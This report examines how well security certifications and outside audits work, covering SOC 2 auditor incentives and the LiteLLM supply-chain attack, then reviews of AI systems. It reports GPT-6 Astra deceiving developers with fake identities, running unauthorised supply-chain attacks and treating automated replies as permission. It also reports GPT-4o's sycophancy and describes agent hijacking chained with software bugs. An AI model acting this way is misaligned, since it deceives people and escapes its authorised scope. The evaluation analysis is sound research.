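Gandal and colleagues cite research by Kwon and Johnson, who found that US hospitals that invested in security before a breach were less likely to have one later. It is reasonable to believe that basic controls help, although nobody has measured precisely how much. For the refund vendor, the benefit applies to its laptops, servers and passwords, but none of the six basic controls stops a trick email from misleading the agent.

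### Does a certificate show that the controls are in place?

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme covers firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection and software updates. For the basic certificate, a company completes an online assessment, a board member signs it and an assessor reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the company's systems. The basic certificate therefore relies much more on what the company reports about itself.

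The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which oversees Cyber Essentials with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), paid a research company to evaluate the scheme. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) found that, among 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With so few answers, the true share could easily be anywhere from 29 to 55 per cent. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company choose controls to suit its risks, so these organisations may still have complied with it. But a customer who assumes that the certificate guarantees all the basic controls may be wrong.

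A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators compared ISO/IEC 27001 certification with technical security, but it did not count breaches. According to researcher Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard's staff page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the analysis predicted a significant improvement for small operators, was inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicated a negative effect for large ones. One guess is that small operators may have had few written procedures before they sought a certificate, while large ones may have spent time on documents that their engineers could have spent on equipment. The results make it hard to assume that the same certificate improves security everywhere.

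Investors have also reacted differently to the two certificates. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) compared share price movements after certification with those normally expected. Prices rose after 145 Cyber Essentials awards to large British companies and fell after 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications worldwide. Investors may have worried about the cost of ISO/IEC 27001, or suspected that a company was responding to an undisclosed breach. An earlier study of US companies, cited in the paper, found that prices rose after ISO/IEC 27001 announcements. Share prices are weak evidence about security because they reflect investors' expectations.

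### Why certified organisations look safer

A certificate that does nothing can appear to prevent breaches if careful companies are more likely to get one, which is a selection effect. Suppose there are 1,000 careful companies, of which 2 per cent suffer a breach each year, and 1,000 careless ones, of which 10 per cent do, whether or not they are certified. If 800 careful and 100 careless companies get certified, the certified group has 26 breaches among 900 companies, or 2.9 per cent. The uncertified group has 94 among 1,100, or 8.5 per cent. The certified group's breach rate is 66 per cent lower only because a larger share of its companies are careful.

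Selection effects can also make a useful certificate look ineffective. DSIT's evaluation shows that nearly 31 per cent of large private businesses hold Cyber Essentials, compared with only 0.2 per cent of private businesses with fewer than ten staff. If attackers prefer large targets, a comparison that ignores size will be biased against the scheme.

The best-known figures for Cyber Essentials come from insurance. DSIT reports that, in the NCSC's 2023 review, claims from 2022 were 80 per cent lower among certified organisations than among uncertified ones with the same insurance policy. Comparing organisations with the same policy is better than comparing them at random, but the two groups may still differ in how careful they are.

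By October 2024 the figure had become 92 per cent. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister used it to claim that the government could "now prove" the scheme's value. The speech describes certified organisations as 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. A UK government press release instead refers to "92% fewer insurance claims", which could mean the total number of claims rather than the rate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* counts just over 31,000 certified organisations among more than five million that could apply. If all of them had the same insurance and the same risk of a claim, the certified group would make over 99 per cent fewer claims in total because it is much smaller. Only a comparison of claim rates is informative, and to check it a reader would need the number of policies and claims in each group.

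A lower rate of insurance claims also does not necessarily mean fewer breaches. Some certified organisations get cyber insurance with the certificate at no extra cost, and they may be less likely to claim after a breach than organisations that chose and paid for their own policy.

The DSIT evaluation did not measure successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. The evaluators relied instead on measures such as confidence, and 82 per cent of the scheme's users were confident that its controls protected them against common threats. Organisations that had never held the certificate reported similarly high confidence in their understanding of cyber security, which the evaluators thought was probably overconfidence. The sample of users was not random, because they received the survey through certifiers and publicity, and the evaluators could not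 match the two groups in detail.

Evidence from organisations that are required to certify is more persuasive than a comparison between volunteers and everyone else, because selection matters less. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, requires Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* quotes the company as reporting a fall of about 80 per cent in security incidents, which the company links to the controls. Other changes could have contributed to the fall, and IASME, which published the figure, runs the certification scheme.

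The most striking figures come from HITRUST, a company whose certificates are common in healthcare. According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62 per cent of the computing environments it had certified reported no breach in 2025. HITRUST contrasts this with surveys in which 40 per cent or more of companies had suffered one, but the two kinds of figure differ in several ways:

- HITRUST counts breaches only inside the certified environment. The surveys ask about the whole company.
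- One of the surveys counts any "breach or attack", so an attack that failed may qualify.
- Some surveys ask whether a company has ever had a breach, with no one-year limit.
- Certified companies have to report breaches to HITRUST, but a company that fears losing its certificate has a reason to delay, or may not have noticed the intrusion.

Besides relying on that duty, HITRUST searches public sources for breaches. After a year, an outside assessor also asks holders of its most thorough certificate about breaches. HITRUST acknowledges that no central record of breaches exists. These checks make the count more believable than a survey of customers would be, but they cannot make the comparison fair.

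HITRUST also points to an improvement from 99.41 per cent in 2024, a fall from about six breaches per 1,000 environments to about four. A change of that size could easily be chance unless HITRUST had certified roughly 8,000 environments in each year. None of the 50 largest healthcare breaches that US authorities listed in 2025 occurred in a HITRUST-certified environment. Interpreting that result requires knowing how much of the country's patient data sits in such environments. If the share is 2 per cent, for example, one would expect only about one of the 50 breaches there even if certification had no effect.

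### What does the audit add?

To measure the value of an audit, researchers would have to compare companies with the same controls, some with an audit and some without. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison. A company that installs two-factor login because an auditor is coming does get safer, but it might get the same benefit from two-factor login without the audit.

An audit may reveal that a company lacks a control it thought it had, and the prospect of another audit may stop the company from letting controls lapse. DSIT makes the second argument for annual certification. HITRUST has data on the first. In 2025, 65 per cent of its most thorough assessments required the company to make at least one correction. Across all its assessments, the most common gap was a failure to review regularly who had access to which accounts. Companies returning for a mid-level assessment needed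 half as many corrections as the average customer. They may have improved, but some may only have learned what assessors look for, and companies that struggled may not have come back.

A better study would assign audits at random. The UK government has already paid for 311 small organisations to install controls and obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, according to IASME. In a future programme, officials could give every applicant the same help with controls and choose at random which ones also get an outside audit. But if 5 per cent of the unaudited organisations suffered a breach each year and audits halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 organisations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to look equally hard for breaches in both groups, or audits might appear to increase breaches by revealing more of them.

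### LiteLLM and Delve

The software library LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials. In March 2026 attackers used its Python package to steal passwords. At about the same time, a blogger accused a company of faking audit evidence, and that company had reportedly handled LiteLLM's certification. The attack does not prove that evidence was faked, nor does the alleged faking explain the attack, although many readers connected the two stories.

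TechInformed traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing new releases:

1. On 19 March, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, according to Aqua Security, which maintains it.
2. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a known version, and its release process used the compromised scanner.
3. The passwords for publishing LiteLLM were stored in that environment as fixed values, so whoever controlled the scanner could reach them.
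4. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. They collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets from users' machines and sent them to an outside address.
5. PyPI blocked the packages after about 40 minutes. A bug in the malware had caused a crash that exposed it.

PyPI recorded almost 3.5 million downloads of LiteLLM in one day at the end of March. At that rate, there would be nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although users who had pinned an older version would not have received the malicious code. LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials, paused new releases and hired Mandiant, Google's security investigators. It said its own cloud service and official container image had not used the malicious packages.

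The dispute about certification had started before the attack. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits. In *Delve* (2026), the anonymous writer deepdelver, who claims to work for one of the start-up's clients, accused it of supplying invented evidence and writing auditors' conclusions in advance. The invented evidence allegedly included minutes of board meetings that never happened. The writer also accused outside audit firms of approving the results without genuinely checking them.

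Delve denies this. TechInformed reports that the company said on 20 March that it does not conduct audits or issue fake SOC 2 reports, and that independent licensed auditors produce the final reports. Delve added that customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. Four days later, it offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says that Delve disputes parts of the allegations and that the matter is still unfolding.

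TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Even a sound, honest audit could have missed the malware. A Type II report covers a past period, and the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared only five days after the malicious Trivy releases. An auditor who saw a security scanner in the release process would normally have counted it in LiteLLM's favour.

The auditor could have found the weaknesses that let the attacker through, such as the unpinned scanner and the fixed passwords, if they existed during her audit and were within its scope. SOC 2 also has a criterion on how a company manages its suppliers, but an accountant can assess this by checking contracts and supplier reviews without inspecting every tool's configuration. But if the accusations against Delve are true, customers had no good reason to rely on the affected reports, whether or not anyone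 attacked the companies those reports described.

On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001 credentials with Vanta, another compliance-software company, and use independent auditors to check its controls. As of 31 March, LiteLLM had not named the auditors or given a date, and Delve was still denying the accusations.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

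A SOC 2 auditor is hired by the company she examines. If she charges the refund vendor £20,000 a year and expects to keep it as a client for ten years, a harsh opinion could cost her £200,000 in fees. A fault she overlooks mainly harms the shop, which pays her nothing. She could lose her licence or be sued for careless work, but only if somebody discovers it.

Software companies that prepare clients for audits can make the conflict worse. A company that recommends auditors may send one firm hundreds of clients, so an auditor who displeases the company could lose far more than one client's fee. AICPA rules require accountants to be independent in fact and in appearance. Readers of the finished report can see who signed it, but they usually can't tell who referred the client to the auditor or who wrote the first draft.

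The AICPA's main remedy is peer review. Every three years, another accountant examines a sample of a firm's work and grades the firm. The reviewer understands the job and can notice that a file contains no real testing. However, the firm under review normally chooses and pays the reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the firm. Three years is also a long gap when a new firm can issue hundreds of reports in its first year.

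Under public inspection, an audit firm no longer chooses its reviewer. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It chooses which audits to examine, publishes some of its findings and can punish firms. It does not inspect SOC 2 reports, but a similar body could.

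Such a body would need to repeat only a few audits to catch a firm that routinely cuts corners. If it re-examined 3 per cent of all reports at random, it would check about six a year from a firm that issues 200. If a quarter of that firm's reports were worthless, six checks would have an 82 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of finding at least one. A firm with a single bad report would usually go undetected. Inspectors would also have to test some of the controls themselves, because a well-made false record can look better than an honest one.

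HITRUST already runs a private form of central checking. Outside assessors do the fieldwork, but HITRUST reviews every assessment and issues the certificate. With SOC 2, the accounting firm that does the work also issues the report. HITRUST's reviewers can compare assessors and notice one whose clients all get suspiciously similar results. But HITRUST has a commercial reason to keep customers happy, so it would also be useful for an outsider to check a sample.

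A more far-reaching reform could have vendors pay a levy into a common fund, which would assign each vendor an auditor and pay the auditor a fixed fee. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues tested a similar arrangement with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where private auditors measured pollution. Under the usual system, the plants chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's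 security.

Customers could pay instead, but each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. If a £20,000 audit of the refund vendor is worth £100 to each of 500 shops, they gain £50,000 together, but no single shop would pay for it. Insurers have more at stake per company, though the complications described earlier for AIUC apply.

### The case for letting the vendor pay

When the vendor pays, it can show one report to all 500 shops. Without that report, each shop would have to send its own questionnaire or auditor, and the vendor's engineers would spend much of the year answering them. In the DSIT survey, 76 per cent of organisations that had held Cyber Essentials reported that it reduced the checks customers demanded. The scheme also certifies more than 30,000 organisations a year at little cost to the government, because the organisations pay the fees.

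The vendor can also choose an auditor who understands its technology. Specialists who can test an AI agent are scarce, and a central fund might send the refund vendor an accountant who has never seen one. A vendor may be more willing to show its weaknesses to an auditor it trusts to keep them secret. Accounting firms also have reputations to protect, and a large firm would lose far more from a public scandal than it could gain from one lenient opinion.

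These advantages do not require the vendor to have complete control over who examines it. A public body could let vendors choose from a list of qualified auditors, limit how many years each auditor stays, and repeat a few randomly chosen audits. The vendor would still pay, and customers would still share one report. This would cost much less than replacing the present system, and the repeated audits would show for the first time how often SOC 2 reports are wrong. Mondaq suspects that practices like those alleged against Delve are unusual but concedes that it cannot tell how widespread they are.

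## What have outside reviews of AI systems found?

Outside reviewers have found serious faults in AI systems that the makers had already tested and, in some cases, sold. Much less is publicly known about what happened to those faults afterwards.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biological safety tried to misuse it. Of their 110 attempts, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and engineers made repairs before the launch, according to VentureBeat. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used early access to learn how the product's parts fit together, then attacked the released version and found two flaws of a different kind.

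Both were conventional software faults that seemed useless to an attacker until the team combined them with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection that takes over an agent's actions. OpenAI reports that the combined attack worked about half the time. At that rate, an attacker who made four independent attempts would succeed at least once about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

A discovery like this takes two kinds of expert, as an invented case shows. Suppose the refund vendor's payment server has a bug that lets an oddly formed request trigger a refund, but the server accepts requests only from the computer that runs the agent. A penetration tester finds the bug and rates it as minor because no outsider can reach the server. A specialist in prompt injection finds that a trick email can make the agent open any web address, and rates that as minor because the refund tool still enforces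 its limits. Together the two faults are serious, because an attacker could write an email that makes the agent open an address containing the oddly formed request, and the server would issue the refund because the request came from the right computer.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether the model would attack only authorised targets. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. On 28 September, it announced that Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with software that the victim will later install, as happened to users of LiteLLM.

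GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

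Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The refund vendor could cause the same problem by sending the agent's questions to a mailbox that automatically replies "thank you, please proceed as you see fit".

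OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

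Both sets of results can be correct. A model may follow the rules on ordinary coding tasks and still break them in a scenario that offers it a way around an obstacle. AISI found information from earlier incidents useful for assessing the model, so its test was probably closer to the situations in which agents had already misbehaved. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

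AISI's main doubt about its result is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The 29.2 per cent figure comes from testing the model without its usual safeguards, so it is a poor estimate of how often the product on sale would do this.

Reviewers can also reach different conclusions about a model's abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model consistently exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. In December 2026, AISI published results from a test on a hardened network it had built to resemble a research company's. Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened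 cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for its successor.

"Hardened" may mean different things in the two reviews. The amount of computing also matters, since AISI has found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more of it. AISI's network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's. Nobody was watching for intruders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network and skip a step that AISI had meant them to complete. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

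### Hospital warnings and Singapore's pilot

The best-known outside review of reliability comes from medicine. Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the model's warnings with what happened in 38,455 stays at their hospital over about ten months.

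At an alert setting that Epic recommended, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. Only 12 per cent of its alerts were for patients with sepsis. The Michigan researchers also measured how often the model scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. They found 63 per cent, while Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent. Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because a model that never gave an alert would have been correct for 93 per cent of stays.

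Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records. A second Michigan study, from 2024, found that much of the original model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected an infection, which partly explained its poor performance. Over a whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

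Michigan's researchers could check the model without seeing inside it because the hospital had both the scores and the patients' outcomes. This was a second-party check, since the hospital was Epic's customer. The shop could do something similar by having staff decide 500 past refund cases without seeing the agent's answers, then counting the disagreements.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot tried to make outside testing of this kind more common. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, which the country's digital regulator set up, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital worked with SoftServe, for example, and Tookitaki, whose software helps banks investigate suspicious payments, worked with Resaro. The published lessons are mostly about how to test:

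- Risks depend on the use, so the pairs had to spend time deciding which failures mattered before they could design a test.
- Hardly anyone had suitable test data ready. People and AI models had to create realistic, unusual and hostile cases.
- Checking only the final output was often not enough. The refund agent might reach the right decision after looking up the wrong order, and a tester would see this only in the intermediate steps.
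- Language models can grade far more answers than people can, but people need to check a sample of the grades.

These lessons are useful to anyone planning a review, but they do not show how often the 17 applications failed or whether they improved afterwards. The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more careful than most.

### Did anyone check the repairs?

The best-documented repairs came from AISI's review of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams spoke about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to software fixes, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. Some reports concerned settings that let harmful inputs or outputs bypass the moderation system.

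OpenAI gave AISI internal policy documents, models with some safeguards removed, and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This help let AISI find some failures that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to reach. By the end, AISI judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger. An attack that worked across the whole system required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings during development, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing it.

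The repairs made attacks harder but did not rule them out. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, every system the AI Security Institute tested over two years could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase.

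In a 2026 pilot review, two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They had not verified the company's fixes when they published a summary in October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

| Review | Access | Dates | Repair | Outside check of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
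| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Early access, then the released product | July 2025 | OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day | OpenAI's account mentions none |
| AISI, biological safeguards | Prototypes, internal policies, monitors' reasoning | May to August 2025 | Changes to software, enforcement and classifiers | AISI attacked the improved versions |
| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | The model before release, cyber classifiers off | Results published September 2026 | OpenAI's standard safeguards should block the behaviour | This test had the cyber classifiers off |
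| METR and Redwood, monitoring | Internal code, documents and some staff | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | OpenAI reports patches to its production safeguards | The reviewers had not checked them |
| University of Michigan, Epic's sepsis model | Scores and patient records | About ten months of hospital stays, 2018–19 | Epic revised the model in 2022 | Each hospital needs its own, if it trains the model on its own records |

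Most of the public detail about the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and their repair comes from OpenAI itself. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), a short statement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, confirms that the work led to concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' own posts for the rest. OpenAI may well have repaired both flaws properly, but readers have to rely on the company's account.

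A proper check of a fix includes new attacks as well as the old one. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI wrote new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, they succeeded far more often. If the refund vendor blocks one trick email, a reviewer should therefore spend a few hours trying to write a different one that exploits the same weakness.

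### The terms of access

The access a company gives reviewers affects what they can find. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, and white-box access lets the reviewer examine the weights, training data and development records. The report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

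Developers have real reasons to limit reviewers' access. Hurel and colleagues list risks including theft of the model, accidental exposure of secrets, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the review ends. They recommend familiar precautions such as least privilege and time limits. But they also describe a deadlock in which developers restrict access because they fear these risks, and reviewers then lack the information for a good assessment.

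OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood was one compromise between outside access and secrecy. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times also reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to rivals. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

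Unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement lets readers know whether they are missing something important without revealing the company's secrets.

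The next step is the embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company for an extended period. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, and Anthropic has named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would detect it |
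| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, in separate assessments of the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, to find faults and misalignment |
| Accenture | Anthropic | How Anthropic trains, builds and deploys its models |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI may provide, depending on the assessment: unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. This is far more access than a black-box tester gets, and some of it resembles what the AI Assurance Levels require above AAL-1. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is closer to consulting than to assurance because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

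Anthropic promises Accenture's reviewers access comparable to an employee's, but it will pay for the review directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture earns much more from the partnership than from the review, a harsh report could cost it far more than the review fee. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access and reporting, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

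METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without a fee, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The summary covers whether the model could speed up AI research. As Tom's Guide points out, METR explicitly states that the summary does not assess the model's alignment. A customer who hears only that "METR reviewed Opus 5.5" could easily assume that it assessed alignment too.

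The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, found in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations could rigorously and securely assess the most capable models. It also found no technical standards for testing dangerous abilities, which makes it hard to compare results from different reviewers.

Some outside reviews don't require negotiating access with developers. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by two former OpenAI employees, used dozens of reports on five developers' safety practices to grade them on six practices, including monitoring, control of models and openness to outside review. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google a D+, xAI a D− and Meta an F, according to Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters. Google got credit for having a plan but lost some because it had not yet carried out its latest one.

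Guidelight could apply the same criteria to all five companies, and no company could choose which practices Guidelight examined. But a reviewer who works from documents can't tell a company with poor safeguards from one that has good safeguards and publishes little about them. Such a reviewer will also rarely find a fault that the company doesn't know about. The refund vendor's manual may truthfully describe an alarm for unusual payments, and only someone who tests the alarm will discover that it ignores payments under £50.

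### Why a list of findings is not a detection rate

A review's detection rate is the share of existing serious flaws that it finds. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many the product had. Two would be most of them if there were three, but only 5 per cent if there were 40. The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies have more reason to publicise a flaw that they fixed in a day than one that took them a year, and a review that found nothing may never become public.

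A reviewer's detection rate can be measured by planting faults. The refund vendor could put ten known faults into a copy of its system and hire a reviewer who doesn't know where they are. If she finds seven, her detection rate for faults of that kind is about 70 per cent. Researchers use a similar method in auditing games, where one team prepares models with a hidden problem and another team looks for it. In December 2025 AISI described a game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. The weakness of planting faults is that people choose the kinds they already know about, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

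Another method, capture-recapture, comes from biologists who count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was about half of all the fish.

The same reasoning applies to faults. Suppose two reviewers examine the refund agent independently. The first finds 12 faults and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists.

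1. The second reviewer found six of the first reviewer's 12 faults, or half.
2. If she searched independently, she should have found about half of all the faults, including those the first reviewer missed.
3. She found ten, so there are about 20 in all. In general, the estimate is the product of the two totals divided by the overlap: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.
4. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain unseen.

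The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the lists had shared five faults, the estimate would have been 24 faults in total, including seven unseen. If they had shared seven, it would have been about 17, including two unseen.

Independence matters even more than sample size. Reviewers tend to find the same easy faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose the agent has 10 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 30 hard ones, which each has a 10 per cent chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 12 faults, and about 8.4 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 17 faults, with only one or two unseen, when there are actually 40, with about 24 unseen.

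When reviewers specialise, the formula can instead overestimate the number of faults. If one reviewer examines only the payment software and the other sends only trick emails, they may have just one finding in common even if together they have found nearly every fault. With 12 findings from one, 10 from the other and one in common, the formula gives an estimate of 120. The method therefore works best when both reviewers have similar skills, the same scope and no shared list of things to try. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, because it leaves out faults that neither reviewer could have recognised.

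A detection rate also determines how far a clean report can be trusted. Suppose experience suggests that 20 per cent of agents like this one have a serious fault, and that reviews expose half of the faulty agents and never report a serious fault that isn't there. Out of 100 such agents, 20 are faulty and the review exposes ten of them. The other 90 get a clean report, including the ten faulty agents that the review missed.

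Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(fault | clean report) = (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 11 per cent

The clean report lowered the shop's estimate of the chance that its agent is faulty from 20 per cent to 11, which is useful but well short of proof. A clean report from a review that exposes 90 per cent of faulty agents would have lowered it to about 2 per cent. The shop could also pay for a second review that exposes half of faulty agents. If that review is independent of the first and also finds nothing, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent. If the second reviewer sends the same test emails to the same copy of the agent, the estimate stays close to 11 per cent.

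## Which failures got past review, and why?

Nobody knows what share of serious faults reviews miss, but several companies have explained how particular faults got past review. Those accounts are easier to learn from if we count a fault as missed only when it was within the review's scope. This definition excludes some failures that left people unprotected, because a reviewer may work carefully within the wrong scope.

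Six causes cover most of the published cases, often two or three at a time. At the refund vendor they might look like this:

- outside scope: the reviewer tests the refund agent, and the fault is in the wholesale agent that nobody mentioned;
- changed after review: the tests date from April, and the vendor edits the instructions in May;
- test unlike use: staff test with short, polite emails, and customers send long, angry ones;
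- too little access: the reviewer can't see the payment log, where the double refunds appear;
- warning overruled: a tester reports that the agent seems too generous, and managers launch it anyway;
- control not operating: the vendor has an alarm for unusual payments, but someone switched it off in March.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks it uses before such a release:

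- offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality;
- spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves;
- safety evaluations, mostly about harm that a malicious user could do;
- a trial with a small number of users, which OpenAI judges by their ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and people in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave the evaluation and trial results more weight than the testers' vague impression and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

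OpenAI's review covered sycophancy at least in general terms, because the company's published rules for its models discourage it and the staff who do spot checks are supposed to know those rules well. But none of the formal release tests measured it, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

The user trial also had a flaw that a larger trial would not have fixed. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI uses similar ratings to judge its trials, so a model that learns to please users will also do well in the trial. The refund vendor would make the same mistake if it judged a trial by customer satisfaction, because an agent that paid every claim would get the best score.

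OpenAI tested several changes separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial. In its early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main training reward, which had limited sycophancy.

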